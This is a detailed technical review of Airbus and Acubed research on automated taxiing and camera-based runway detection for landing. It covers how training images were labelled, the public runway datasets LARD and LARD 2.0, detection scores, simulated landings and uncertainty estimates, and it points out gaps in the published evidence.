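- In May 2024 Airbus expected to demonstrate automated taxiing on an A350-1000 in the last quarter of that year, with the gate-to-gate mission as the project's final phase.
- In March 2025, according to FlightGlobal, UpNext tested the systems in an A350 on the ground, in real traffic. It planned to begin flight tests in early 2026. The mission would include a simulated weather problem, for which the system would propose another airport and the crew would decide whether to accept.
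- After the Charles de Gaulle trials, Aerospace America reported that it was not yet clear whether the taxiing and anti-collision software would move to the A350. This fits poorly with FlightGlobal's account, unless the ground tests in March used only part of the software.
- In June 2026 Airbus still described the mission as yet to come, and called it the last research step before decisions on industrialisation and certification.

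On 8 October 2026 Airbus published its closing story, *Cleared for departure*, with a summary saying that Optimate had reached the end of its test campaign. The summary mentions lessons learned but no A350 flight. Comoglio's summary two days later describes 500 hours on the tarmac testing "gate-to-gate ground operations", which could mean taxiing alone. Whether the A350 mission took place remains unconfirmed. Airbus would probably have advertised an automated gate-to-gate flight by an A350, so its absence from both summaries makes it slightly less likely that the flight happened, but each summary is only one sentence long.

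### The state of vision-based landing in 2026

At the VivaTech trade fair in Paris in June 2026, Airbus showed its Vision Landing Application, which uses AI to analyse runway features in images from onboard cameras in real time. Airbus says the goal is an "additional and independent positioning source" to guide the pilots, the aircraft or both. By contrast, ATTOL's landings in January 2020 used neither ILS nor GPS.

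A camera system is easier to justify as a second source of position than as the only one. Suppose that the camera system and a satellite receiver each give a dangerously wrong position once in 100,000 landings, and that their errors are independent. Both would then be wrong on the same landing only once in ten billion. If only one were wrong, the two positions would disagree, and the crew could abandon the approach if the disagreement appeared early enough. The learned component would therefore not need to be close to perfect. However, Airbus also wants to land aircraft where satellite navigation is unavailable and at remote airstrips with no ground equipment, which is where vision-based landing would be most useful. The only independent check on the camera's position there would be the inertial estimate, which drifts with time.

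Airbus calls the technology "still in the research phase and far from commercial certification". Matthieu Gallas, who leads its fast-track work on autonomy, gave Wormald the same assessment in *Airbus's edge-AI vision could help pilots land jets without ground assistance*. Asked whether public opinion would affect the timetable, Gallas instead cited certification, the long work of gathering evidence of performance, uncertainty about what regulators will require of AI, and the time needed to develop aircraft hardware and software.

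Airbus and Gallas both state that engineers must be able to see every line of code on board and must fully understand the hardware, which has limited computing power. These conditions are necessary, but they do not solve the traceability problem of neural networks.

Airbus also announced in June 2026 that it had refocused its main development work in a multidisciplinary research organisation in Europe, which it did not name. Its account of the past decade's research does not mention Acubed, the Silicon Valley centre whose software guided ATTOL's last flight and which later ran its own data-collection campaign.

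## Training and testing the runway detector at Acubed

Airbus has published almost no measurements from its demonstrators, but Acubed has described in some detail how it built and trained its runway detector, mostly in blog posts by its engineers. These posts cover methods much more thoroughly than results. Preparing the images and their labels seems to have taken far more work than building the network.

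### One network with several outputs

The early Wayfinder network, which Acubed described while ATTOL was still running, was a heavily modified Single Shot MultiBox Detector (SSD). An ordinary SSD finds objects in one pass over the image. It starts from a fixed set of candidate boxes and, for each one, outputs a score for every class of object and small corrections to the box's position and size. Acubed kept this part to draw boxes around runways and their markings, and added three numerical outputs for the distance to the runway, the localizer deviation and the glideslope deviation.

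All these outputs depend on the same early layers, and each task has its own final layers, called heads. Training such a network usually reduces a weighted sum of the errors on all the tasks. Acubed expected learning the tasks together to improve generalisation. A quirk of one runway's surroundings might help the network guess the distance there, but it is less likely to also help with the boxes and both deviations.

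A single image does not always show how far away the runway is, however, or whether the aircraft is on the correct glideslope. A runway 60 m wide looks as wide from 4 km as a 45 m runway does from 3 km. Some airports also use a steeper glideslope than the standard 3 degrees. An aircraft on a 3.5-degree path is on the glideslope at an airport that uses that angle, but half a degree too high at a standard airport, even though the view is the same. The early version of the network processed each frame separately, but Acubed planned to use sequences of images and to supply the network with runway dimensions and nonstandard glideslopes.

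### Why people could not label the images

Acubed began with images from a few landings at Toulouse-Blagnac, and people had drawn runway boxes on only a small fraction of them. Labeling more images by hand was slow. According to Acubed's *Manual Data Labeling for Vision-Based Machine Learning and AI*, an annotator needed 40 to 60 seconds per image on each pass, and good labels took three passes. For 100,000 images, that comes to 3,300 to 5,000 hours. Five million images, about as many as Acubed later collected in one campaign, would take one person, working full-time, roughly a century.

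The labels also had to be precise. The smallest objects were about 20 pixels across, and Acubed wanted boxes no more than 3 pixels too large, so annotators had to zoom in until they could see individual pixels. Even that tolerance is loose for landing, because a box 3 pixels too wide at 3 nautical miles makes the calculated distance about 600 m too short. Annotators made more mistakes towards the end of a batch.

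The remaining problem was that a person can draw a box around a runway but, however careful, cannot tell from a photograph that the aircraft is 0.2 degrees above the glideslope.

### Computing the labels instead

Acubed's solution was to calculate the labels from the aircraft's recorded position:

1. The software takes the aircraft's position and attitude at the moment the camera took the image.
2. It uses the camera's place and angle on the aircraft to work out where the camera was and which way it pointed.
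3. It looks up the real-world coordinates of the runway and its markings, which Acubed extracted from satellite imagery.
4. It projects those points into the image, which gives the pixels where they should appear.

The software does pose estimation in reverse, starting from a known position and solving for the pixels. It calculates the distance and both deviations directly from the aircraft's position, without using the image.

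This also avoided a circular problem. A good network can label images for training the next one, but the first needs accurate labels from another source. Carmakers can start from public datasets, but Acubed's *Automatic Data Labeling Strategies for Vision-Based Machine Learning and AI* explains that aviation had no equivalent at the time.

Computed labels also have errors. With a focal length of 3,000 pixels, an error of 0.1 degrees in the camera's direction moves the projected runway by about 5 pixels, which is a fifth of the runway's width at 3 nautical miles. A clock error of a tenth of a second would cause this if the nose were rising or falling at one degree per second. Position errors matter more at short range. An error of one metre shifts a point 300 m away by 10 pixels. Acubed later fitted its test aircraft with a precise fibre-optic inertial unit and a laser altimeter, which should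 have reduced these errors.

An error repeated in every image is harder to deal with. Acubed's *The Role of Data Curation and Data Labeling in Vision-Based Machine Learning* warns that a well-trained network reproduces the errors in its ground truth. If a slightly misaligned camera shifts the labels in both the training and test images, a network that has learned the shift will still score well. Finding the error requires a check that does not use the same projection, such as carefully measuring a small sample by hand.

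### Approaches flown in a simulator

Acubed made synthetic images with X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator, while it waited for more flight data. Engineers matched the simulated camera's resolution and lens to those of the real camera, then adjusted the images to imitate the real camera's exposure and the way bright areas wash out. They could choose the airport, weather and time of day, and the simulator supplied the aircraft's exact position for every label.

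They also deliberately flew wandering approaches. Real approaches stay close to the correct path, so a network trained only on them could achieve a small average error by always estimating a deviation near zero. It would then fail when the aircraft drifted off course and the autopilot needed a correction. Few crews would agree to fly an airliner off course hundreds of times near a busy airport.

On these synthetic images, the network reliably detected the runway from several miles away, and its distance estimates were typically within a few percent. Its localizer and glideslope estimates needed more work. Acubed also wrote that the network, trained only on synthetic images, performed "surprisingly well on real images", but Acubed gave no figure. These results predate the April 2020 landing and describe an early prototype.

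### What an error of 0.1 degrees means

Acubed explained the difficulty with angles by pointing out that 0.1 degrees is a lot when the glideslope range is only ±0.7 degrees. It is a seventh of the range on either side. One nautical mile (1,852 m) from the touchdown aim point, the corresponding error in height is

1,852 m × tan(0.1°) ≈ 3.2 m

The aircraft should be about 97 m up at that point. A distance error can have a similar effect if the system uses distance to calculate height. A 3% error, which is within Acubed's "few percent", would make the height wrong by 2.9 m.

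The effect of the 3.2 m height error depends on whether the angular error is constant. With a constant error of 0.1 degrees, the aircraft would follow a slightly steeper or shallower line to the same aim point, and the height error would shrink to 0.9 m by 500 m out. A fluctuating error is worse, because a swing from 0.1 degrees too high to 0.1 degrees too low gives the autopilot a false height change of about 6.5 m. A network that processes each frame separately does not smooth such jumps. Later software can filter them out, but filtering adds delay to the control loop.

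The same angle can correspond to a larger distance sideways, because a localizer antenna normally stands beyond the far end of the runway. For an aircraft touching down 3,000 m from the antenna, 0.1 degrees is still about 5 m.

### The Bay Area flights and a detector for day and night

In July 2020 Acubed began flying its own test aircraft, a twin-engined Beechcraft Baron 58, to airports around San Francisco Bay. By the end of the year it had collected millions of images. Acubed's *The Short and the Long of It* reports that the system met accuracy requirements derived from Category III guidance more than 90% of the time on the validation images, and slightly less often on the test images. Acubed said these results were not quite good enough.

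The validation score is somewhat credible because Acubed kept those images from the machine-learning team during development and ran the system on them only once. But it is hard to tell from "90% of the time" how often a landing would succeed. An airliner at 140 knots covers the last 3 nautical miles in about 77 seconds, so the other 10% would be nearly eight seconds of bad estimates. A filter can probably remove them if they are isolated frames, but the landing may fail if they come together just before touchdown. Acubed did not say how the bad estimates were distributed, or whether the validation images included runways that were absent from training.

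All these flights also took place in easy conditions. Acubed's *Project Wayfinder Flight Test Campaign* describes the stable local weather as typical of its base at Palo Alto. Starting in such conditions makes sense for a new test aircraft, but the score provides little evidence of how well the detector works in rain, snow or fog.

Acubed then extended the detector to work at night, when the painted edges of a runway largely disappear and the camera sees lights instead, including approach lights in many patterns. Pilots flew night approaches at nearly all the local airports, and engineers added synthetic night images, some of them of runway 30L at San Jose. According to Acubed's *Wayfinding, Day or Night*, a single network trained on all the images, real and synthetic, could handle both day and night.

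A single network removes the need to decide at dusk which of two networks to trust. But retraining it to improve its night performance can also change how it behaves by day, so engineers have to repeat both sets of tests. Acubed published example images but no accuracy figures for day, night or dusk, and left sun flare, cloud and rain as next steps.

### A sample of 100 airports

In the next campaign, Acubed set out to test whether a sample of airports could represent them all, since it could not visit every one. Smith, Acubed's director of flight test operations, said in the 2024 talk *Vision-Based Landing System* that a self-driving car company can launch in one city and then prepare for another, but an airliner's landing system has to work worldwide.

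Acubed chose 100 US airports with heavy Airbus A320 traffic, including all those in Class B airspace, which surrounds the country's busiest airports. It planned to visit 60 by day, 20 at night and 20 at dusk, with at least four approaches at each. The Baron finished in 81 flying days, despite an engine change halfway through. AIN (2024) reports that the campaign produced over 5 million images.

The number of images makes the sample look larger than it is. Five million images from a few hundred approaches works out to thousands per approach, and consecutive frames are nearly identical. For judging whether the detector works at a new airport, the relevant sample size is the number of airports. The table shows how strong the evidence would be if the detector had worked at every airport in the sample and Acubed had picked the airports at random. Acubed has not published the actual results.

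| Light | Airports | Minimum approaches | 95% upper bound on the share of airports where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 60 | 240 | 4.9% |
| Night | 20 | 80 | 14% |
| Dusk | 20 | 80 | 14% |
| All | 100 | 400 | 3.0% |

Three percent of the nearly 4,000 airports that Airbus aircraft use is about 120. More approaches at the same airports would reveal more about those airports but hardly change these bounds.

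By November 2025, Acubed had visited nearly 200 US airports, flown more than 1,800 approaches and collected almost 23 million images, according to King Air Magazine's *Pioneering the Future of Aviation Safety*. Even a perfect result at 200 randomly chosen airports would lower the overall bound only to about 1.5%.

### Whether the sample can stand for all airports

Acubed chose the airports by traffic rather than at random. Stoschek (2025) says in *Vision-Based Aircraft Functions for Autonomous Flight Systems* that 90% of aircraft operate at fewer than 10% of airports, so a sample of busy airports represents a typical flight better than a random sample would. But busy American airports generally have an ILS already. A camera is most useful at small airports without one, where the markings may be worn and the lighting sparse, and the sample contains few of those.

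The restriction to one country is a more obvious weakness. Many British airports, for example, use an approach-light pattern with several crossbars that differs from the usual American layouts. A detector could perform equally well at all 100 airports and still have trouble with light patterns absent from its training data. Acubed could check this without much expense by testing the trained network at a modest number of airports in other countries, but it has not reported doing so.

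**Camera position and aircraft type.** Acubed first put a camera in the Baron's cockpit, where the curved canopy distorted the image, and later rebuilt the nose with a flat window. Neither position matches an airliner's. At one nautical mile, raising the camera by 3 m changes its angle to the runway by about 0.09 degrees, almost as much as the 0.1-degree error in Acubed's example. As with images from the Optimate truck, a network that outputs the deviations directly may have learned the camera position used in its training data.

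In his talk, Smith described a system that finds reference points on the runway and calculates the aircraft's position from them. This suggests that Acubed had by then moved to a design that calculates the geometry separately, which is easier to adapt to a new camera position. Acubed has since added a larger aircraft, a King Air C90, with seven cameras in the nose and three in the tail. The tail cameras are about 14 feet (4.3 m) above the ground, roughly the height of an A320's belly, and are mainly useful for taxiing.

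The type of aircraft probably matters less, as long as the camera is in the right place. Smith chose the Baron partly because it performs much like an airliner at low altitude. Acubed's *Multiple Approach Flight Imagery & Data to Automate Commercial Aircraft Landings* gives the Baron's approach speeds as 95 to 160 knots, a range that includes the usual approach speeds of an A320. But an airliner flies at a different pitch angle and vibrates differently, so some flights on one would still be necessary.

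AIN reports flights in various weather conditions but gives no breakdown. Smith scheduled day flights for summer, when days are long, and night flights for autumn and winter. He also had the crews avoid icing, except for brief climbs or descents through light ice on the way to the next base. These decisions were sound for a light aircraft with a small crew, but they left gaps in the sample, which probably includes very little snow in daylight. If the detector did worse at night, the cause could be the darkness, the season or the particular 20 airports.

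In Acubed's *Beyond the Image*, from July 2025, Jake Lucas wrote that images of the same runway can give drastically different results, and that data collected only in summer cannot show how the detector performs in winter. Acubed now records the conditions for each image and uses them to decide where to fly next. This is a good way to fill known gaps, but because conditions vary, four approaches at each of 100 airports cannot fully cover even those airports.

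Acubed's *Airbus Validates Computer Vision-Based Technologies to Increase Safety Through Automation* mentions a rare event, an elephant on a runway in Africa. An event that affects one approach in 10,000 has only a 4% chance of occurring in 400 approaches, and about a 16% chance in 1,800. Airliners would still encounter it regularly, because they make tens of thousands of landings a day.

Acubed's long-term solution is to collect data from aircraft in service. Smith described a fleet that records every approach and sends the images back, which would also reveal extended runways and other changes at airports. The software would pick out unusual images for the next round of training. To do that well, it needs a reliable measure of the network's uncertainty, which Acubed has supported separate research on. But regulators would have to approve the system before a fleet could use it to collect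 the missing cases, and each retrained network would need its own evidence. Airbus could avoid part of this problem by recording images on airliners that pilots land as usual.

### Adding synthetic images to the real ones

Until then, Acubed relies on synthetic images for what it cannot photograph. Smith's examples were cloud shadows on the tarmac and a runway left patchy by a rainstorm. The tools have improved since the X-Plane work. Acubed's *The Promise of Synthetic Data and Simulation to Accelerate Autonomous Flight* describes detailed digital copies of airports, which engineers can show at night, in poor visibility or from unusual aircraft attitudes. It also cites a study in which synthetic data produced a 20% gain in accuracy, but the task was recognising aircraft, not runways.

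In May 2025 Stoschek presented the overall plan. Real images cover the core of the operational design domain, and synthetic images fill gaps in the domain and extend it. Acubed then runs the software on large numbers of cases, analyses the failures statistically and tests the software in real time on the kind of computer an aircraft would carry. His slides label the chart data as examples to illustrate the principle, so the charts contain no results.

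The plan is sensible, but it relies most heavily on simulation in the conditions with the fewest real images to check it against. Smith said that the team had to build the synthetic data and prove that it replicates real life by comparing it with real data "in enough cases for a regulator to find acceptable". One way is to recreate a real approach in the simulator, with the same path and light, and see whether the detector makes the same errors on both sets of images. Agreement in clear weather would support using the simulator for other clear approaches, but it would not show that the simulated fog is accurate, because fog changes the image in ways that clear-weather images don't test.

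Acubed has not published such a comparison or a figure for how much synthetic images improve its runway detector. Outside researchers have published more. For example, *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025) adds simulator images to a small set of real ones.

Acubed's statements about its progress are hard to reconcile. Around the beginning of 2024 it rated the project at technology readiness level 3 (proof of concept) on a nine-level scale, even though its software had guided an A350 to a landing almost four years earlier. In June 2025 its chief executive, Victoria Coleman, said in AviationPros' *Dr. Victoria Coleman Talks AI Innovations for Aerospace at Acubed* (2025) that the system had gone from landing an A350 in Toulouse on a sunny morning to being able to land at any US airport in all weather. She added that Acubed was starting to hand it over to engineers in Europe for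 certification. She gave no success rates, and the campaign that Smith described had avoided some of that weather. Unless Acubed has much stronger unreleased results, the European engineers will have to produce most of the evidence for her claim.

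## Public runway images, benchmarks and closed-loop simulation

Researchers outside Airbus could not check claims like these without the trained networks, or at least the images used to train them. Ducoffe and colleagues note that Airbus disclosed neither for ATTOL or DragonFly. The same was true of Daedalean, a company with a similar landing system for smaller aircraft. Acubed has also kept the images from its American flights private. Public collections of runway images showed runways from directly overhead, so they were of little use for training a detector that works on forward views from an approaching aircraft.

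Since 2023, public datasets have let anyone train a runway detector and compare it with others on the same images. But almost all of these images are synthetic, and scores on single images don't measure whether a detector can guide an aircraft through a landing.

### The LARD dataset of 2023

The training set of LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection) has 14,433 synthetic images of 32 runways at 16 airports, or about 450 per runway. The test set has 2,221 synthetic images of 79 runways at 40 other airports, plus 103 real images of 38 runways at 36 airports. (Ducoffe and colleagues give the test total as 2,315, nine fewer than the sum of these.) The real images are frames from YouTube landing videos, mostly filmed from the cockpit.

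The synthetic images come from Google Earth Studio, an animation tool that renders satellite imagery from any viewpoint. A script picks random camera positions inside the landing cone, scattered around the middle of each range. The cone also limits the aircraft's yaw and roll to 10 degrees either way, and its pitch to between level and 8 degrees nose-down.

Labelling LARD's synthetic images takes very little work. Someone records the coordinates of a runway's four corners once, and the software projects them into each image to compute the labels, as Acubed's did. LARD avoids Acubed's sensor errors because the script sets the camera position. People had to mark the corners by hand in the real images, since the videos come with no record of the camera or of the aircraft's position. The real images can therefore be used to test whether a detector finds the corners, but not whether the position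 computed from them is correct.

A set of 36 airports is also small. Even if a detector worked at all of them, and they were a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the share of airports where it fails would be 8%. Google does not disclose how it merges and adjusts its satellite images, so a detector may learn artifacts that no real camera would produce. Still, LARD gave researchers a common test with a stated operational design domain, and others have since used it to study, for example, statistical guarantees for a detector's output.

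### What LARD 2.0 changed

In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) set out to fix three faults in the original LARD. Some of its simulated approaches were unrealistic, all its images came from one tool, and it covered only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial traffic. The new version covers the 260 of the world's 300 busiest airports that have good enough imagery.

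| | LARD | LARD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (150 m to 5.6 km) from the aiming point | 280 m to 6 km from the runway threshold |
| Descent path | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Sideways angle | ±4° | ±3° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | −15° to +5° |
| Roll | ±10° | ±30° far out, ±10° close in |
| Yaw | ±10° | ±24° far out, ±18.5° close in |
| Synthetic sources | 1 | 5 |
| Synthetic images | 16,654 | about 110,000 |
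| Airports | 56 | 260 |

Bougacha and colleagues describe the new cone as tighter, but most of its angular limits are wider. The wider roll and yaw make sense far from the runway, where an aircraft may still be turning onto the approach. The pitch range is harder to explain, because it is centred on 5 degrees nose-down and an airliner normally approaches with its nose slightly raised. The range fits a camera tilted towards the runway better than the aircraft itself. *LARD 2.0*, a set of conference slides by Pagetti, Bougacha and colleagues (2025), gives the same range with the signs reversed. Researchers can tolerate this ambiguity, but a manufacturer would have to resolve it before using the domain to define what a system must handle.

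The runway images in DEEL-AI's *LARD_V2* come from five sources: Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS and two flight simulators, X-Plane and Microsoft Flight Simulator. For each runway, the software picks ten random camera positions in each of three distance bands, and each source renders the same 30 views. DEEL-AI offers the images for download under a licence that permits commercial use.

Rendering the same view in five tools exposed a labelling problem. The same coordinates do not fall on the same spot in every tool, and the open database from which the team took its runway corners is often several metres out. An error of a few metres at a corner makes a label useless. The team therefore built a separate set of corner coordinates for each source:

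1. The software renders the start of each runway from directly above.
2. People review the images and discard those with missing or unreadable markings.
3. A neural network, trained on 500 hand-labelled examples, finds the threshold stripes and with them the runway's two near corners.
4. Geometry converts the pixels back into latitude and longitude.

This is practical, but the ground truth now depends partly on a trained network. If that network consistently places the stripes too far to one side, the labels will contain the same error. Bougacha and colleagues call the corrected coordinates highly accurate but give no error figure.

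At an airport with several runways, the software also determines which ones a detector should find. It marks a runway as inside the domain if the aircraft is within that runway's approach cone, and as "extended" if some value exceeds its limit but stays within twice that limit.

### How the detectors scored

A detector draws boxes on an image and gives each one a confidence value. To judge a box, the scoring program divides the area it shares with the true box by the total area the two cover together. This ratio, the intersection over union (IoU), is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. A box counts as correct if its IoU reaches a chosen threshold.

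Precision is the share of boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of runways that the detector finds. Accepting less confident boxes raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off by averaging precision over all levels of recall. The usual headline score, mAP, also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, while mAP50 uses only the easiest threshold, 0.50.

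Bougacha and colleagues trained two versions of YOLOv8, a fast and widely used detector. They trained one only on runways inside the domain and the other on extended runways as well, then tested both on airports that were in neither training set.

| Runways labelled in training | mAP, inside domain | mAP50, inside domain | mAP, inside and extended | e-mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside domain only | 0.697 | 0.967 | 0.650 | 0.688 |
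| Inside and extended | 0.627 | 0.870 | 0.694 | 0.698 |

The last column gives e-mAP, the team's own metric. Its targets include whichever extended runways give the detector its best score, so the detector is not penalized for either detecting or missing a runway just outside the domain. Under this definition, e-mAP can never be lower than the mAP inside the domain, because the set of extended runways counted can be empty. But the first detector has an e-mAP of 0.688 and an mAP inside the domain of 0.697. The scoring program must therefore differ slightly from the published formula, perhaps by including every extended runway that the detector found.

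The second detector found over 95% of the extended runways, while the first found only about 57%. The second has a lower mAP inside the domain largely because it draws boxes around real runways that this version of the test does not count as correct. It is probably the better choice for a landing system, because an aircraft that has drifted slightly outside the cone still needs to detect the runway.

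The first detector also drew 80,002 boxes for 61,788 labelled runways. Only one box per runway can be correct, so at least 18,000 boxes were duplicates or surrounded something without a label. The detector could still reach an mAP50 of 0.967 because average precision ranks boxes by confidence, and wrong boxes near the bottom of the ranking barely lower the score. A landing system has to choose a confidence cut-off and accept the false detections above it, and mAP50 does not measure how many there would be.

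In a second experiment, the team trained eleven copies of a newer detector, YOLOv11, on different combinations of sources. The copy trained on all five sources did best on average. The copy trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on everything else, which suggests it had learned how X-Plane draws runways. Good results on images from one simulator are therefore weak evidence of how a detector will perform on other images, including real ones.

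The benchmark has no real images for measuring that last step. Pagetti and colleagues ran a detector on a real video of a landing at Lanzarote, an airport outside the dataset, but they give no score, and the weather was sunny.

### From synthetic images to real ones

*Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, by Estelle Chigot and colleagues at Airbus and in Toulouse's aerospace schools, directly tests how well training with synthetic images carries over to real ones. The real images came from a camera-equipped aircraft that visited American airports, which matches Acubed's campaign. They trained on 1,000 real daytime images from 19 airports and 10,000 X-Plane images from 199 airports. They tested on 200 real daytime images and 200 real night images from eight airports absent from the training data.

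The detector, Faster R-CNN, first proposes regions that may contain an object and then examines each one. It had already learned general features from everyday photographs. The table gives its average precision in percent, averaged over the same ten IoU thresholds. For the last two columns, half of the synthetic images showed runways at night. No training set contained a real night image.

| Training images | Day test, synthetic images all by day | Day test, half of synthetic images at night | Night test, half of synthetic images at night |
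|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 58.6 | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Synthetic only | 59.0 | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both, mixed at random | 65.3 | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Both, in equal numbers at each step | 64.0 | 64.7 | 42.0 |
| Both, in equal numbers, with alignment | 63.7 | 67.5 | 43.8 |

"Alignment" means adding a term to the training error that penalises the network for representing real and synthetic runways differently in its layers. This should push the network towards features common to both.

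Synthetic images helped most at night, where they nearly tripled the score. Adding real daytime images to the synthetic ones made almost no difference to the night scores. This supports Acubed's plan to use simulation for conditions it has not photographed. But even with synthetic night images in training, night scores remained 14 to 24 points below day scores, so synthetic images are at best a partial substitute for real night images.

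The smaller differences are less reliable because Chigot and colleagues report only one result per method, from eight airports whose images look much alike. A gap of a point or two could easily disappear with eight different airports. The advantage of mixing real and synthetic images could come from the 180 airports that the synthetic images added or from the new kind of image. Acubed has since visited nearly 200 American airports, so Airbus could separate these two effects by training on real images from all of them.

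Training on X-Plane images alone transferred badly in LARD 2.0, but in Chigot and colleagues' day test it matched training on real images. That result was probably easy to match because the real training set was 1,000 similar images from 19 airports, though Chigot and colleagues also suggest that the earlier training on everyday photographs helped. Their automatic labels add some uncertainty, since a badly calibrated camera or a cloud in front of the runway can make a label wrong.

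### What one pixel is worth

LARD 2.0's images are 1,024 pixels wide and cover a horizontal angle of 60 degrees. The focal length in pixels is therefore

f = 512 / tan(30°) ≈ 887

At 3 nautical miles, or 5,556 m, a runway 45 m wide takes up

887 × 45 / 5,556 ≈ 7.2 pixels

A distance estimate based on the runway's width comes out about 680 m too short if the detector makes the runway one pixel too wide, and about 900 m too long if it makes it one pixel too narrow. With the camera in the earlier example, which had more than three times the focal length, a one-pixel error changed the estimate by a little over 200 m. The error grows with the square of the distance. At 280 m, the near end of the LARD 2.0 domain, the runway is 143 pixels wide and a one-pixel error changes the estimate by only 2 m.

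Such errors barely lower the detection scores. At 3 nautical miles, a box with the right height that is one pixel too wide has an IoU of 7.2 / 8.2, or 0.88, which passes eight of the ten thresholds. A box twice as wide as the runway has an IoU of 0.5 and still counts as correct for mAP50, although its width would put the aircraft at half its true distance. A detector can therefore have an mAP50 of 0.967 and still produce distance errors of more than 2 km.

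In Bougacha and colleagues' design, the software uses the box only to decide where to crop the image, not to compute distance. A second stage then finds the corners and edges of the runway in the crop, and conventional geometry computes the pose. But a box with an IoU of 0.5 may cut off half the runway, including corners that the second stage needs. The benchmark does not test the later stages, so it gives no error in metres or degrees.

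Pixel errors affect directions much less than distances. One pixel near the centre of the image corresponds to about 0.065 degrees, or 6 m sideways at 3 nautical miles. Localizer and glideslope deviations are angles, so a system that computes them from directions in the image can tolerate a poor distance estimate. But it needs accurate heading and pitch from the inertial sensors, because rotating the aircraft shifts the runway in the image just as moving it does.

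### Landing a simulated Boeing 747

In a closed-loop simulation, the output of the vision software steers a simulated aircraft, and the aircraft's movement determines the next image. Testers can therefore measure where the wheels touch down, which they cannot do with a set of separate images. *A Framework for Testing and Verification of Vision-Based Automated Landing*, a University of Illinois thesis, builds such a loop around a neural network that estimates the aircraft's pose, because these networks are so complex that the complete loop is hard to verify by analysis.

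In their ONERA and Airbus study, Kraïem and colleagues used the conventional centreline detector and ILS-type autopilot described earlier. One computer ran a mathematical model of a Boeing 747 in real time, and Microsoft Flight Simulator rendered the view from its camera. Another computer found the centreline in the images and combined it with other measurements in a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the aircraft's position from its motion, then corrects the prediction with each new measurement, giving more weight to measurements with smaller expected errors.

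The team flew to both of Toulouse's parallel runways from three starting positions, at noon in clear weather. They repeated one of the approaches under six visual conditions, including low early light, cloud, snow and a view towards the sun. The aircraft switched to camera guidance about 12 km from the runway. For comparison, the team also flew landings in which the autopilot received the aircraft's exact position.

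In clear weather the paths nearly coincided, with the decimetre-level sideways errors already described. In darker scenes the position error reached almost 2 m far from the runway. A 747's outer wheels are about 6 m from the aircraft's centreline, so even in the touchdowns 3 m off the runway's centreline, the farthest wheels were about 9 m from it, well inside EASA's limit of 21 m.

Several features of the simulation made the task easier than a real landing:

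- The software started from the aircraft's exact position, which told it where in the image to look for the runway.
- Whenever detection failed, the autopilot went back to the aircraft's true position. A real aircraft has no such fallback, and Kraïem and colleagues do not count how often the simulated one used it.
- They left external disturbances and sensor faults to later work.
- They give no distribution of how far along the runway the wheels touched down, although EASA limits that too.

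The study also covers only about a dozen landings, though simulating more would be easy. The last 12 km take just under three minutes at 140 knots, so 100 such simulators could fly three million landings in about two months. If none failed, that would be enough to show a miss rate below one in a million. But the result would hold only for the simulator's images, because there is no equivalent of EASA's wind and turbulence models for what a camera sees.

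### When the detector finds the wrong runway

*A hybrid navigation control solution for autonomous approach and landing* (Öman Lundin, Kraïem and colleagues, 2026) used a learned detector in the same simulation. A YOLOv11 network located the four runway corners, and the Kalman filter also used distance measuring equipment (DME), radio beacons whose replies let an aircraft measure its distance from them. The team simulated six landings at Toulouse, each starting 15 km out.

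The detector often identified the wrong target. On an approach to the left runway, it sometimes detected the parallel right runway with such high confidence that the software passed the right runway's corners to the filter as the left runway's. Between 15 and 6 km out, it frequently missed the correct runway and sometimes detected a runway at another airport or something that was not a runway. LARD 2.0 covers the approach only from 6 km inward, so its benchmark would not test a detector at those distances.

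Even at closer range, the benchmark could count detecting a parallel runway as a success. At 6 km, the extended band reaches 6 degrees, or about 630 m, to either side of a runway's centreline, and parallel runways are often closer together than that. A detector that boxes both runways scores well, as it should. Something else must identify which runway the controller has cleared the aircraft to land on, and the detection score doesn't measure errors in that choice.

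All six landings still went well. The estimated deviations were off by less than 2 m for the localizer and 1 m for the glideslope, and Öman Lundin and colleagues attribute this accuracy to the radio distances. Those distances can be wrong by tens of metres, so the beacons probably helped mainly by keeping the estimate roughly right until the camera had a good view of the correct runway. Relying on beacons also brings back some of the ground equipment that vision-based landing was meant to avoid, and some of the beacons in the test were artificial.

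These landings succeeded despite many false detections, but a landing can also fail when the detector scores well. Suppose a detector shifts every box one pixel to the side. At 3 nautical miles the IoU is still 0.76, and closer in it is higher, so mAP50 does not change. But the autopilot would follow a line that is always off to the same side, and the filter could not average the error away. A safe landing depends on the size, direction and duration of the detector's errors. LARD 2.0 consists of single images from random positions, so it cannot be used to measure duration.

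## Uncertainty estimates, fault detection and formal proofs

During an approach, the aircraft has no ground truth to check its runway detector against, so it needs another way to judge whether the latest output is good enough to steer by. Researchers have tried training the network to estimate its own error, enlarging the bounding boxes it predicts until they contain the runway in a chosen fraction of cases, and proving before flight that certain errors cannot happen.

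### Runway corners with error estimates

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a network to find the four runway corners and estimate how far off each predicted position might be. Most of the team works at Stanford University. A³ by Airbus, the formal name of Acubed, funded the work.

For each corner, the network produces a coarse grid of numbers that are highest where the corner probably lies. The software converts these numbers into probabilities and uses them as weights to average the grid positions. This average can fall between grid cells, so it can be more precise than one pixel. A separate output gives a standard deviation σ, the typical size of the error, for each coordinate.

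Training has to make σ honest. For a true coordinate y and a predicted coordinate μ, the usual penalty is

(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ln σ

If σ is too small, a wrong prediction makes the first term very large. If σ is too large, the second term grows. On average the penalty is lowest when σ matches the real errors. (The formula printed in the paper gives the second term double weight, which would make σ about 30% too small. It may be a misprint.)

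The team tested the network on 1,261 synthetic images from the LARD dataset. The average error was 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, depending on the network's size and design. Versions with more conventional final layers had errors of 1.5 to 10.6 pixels.

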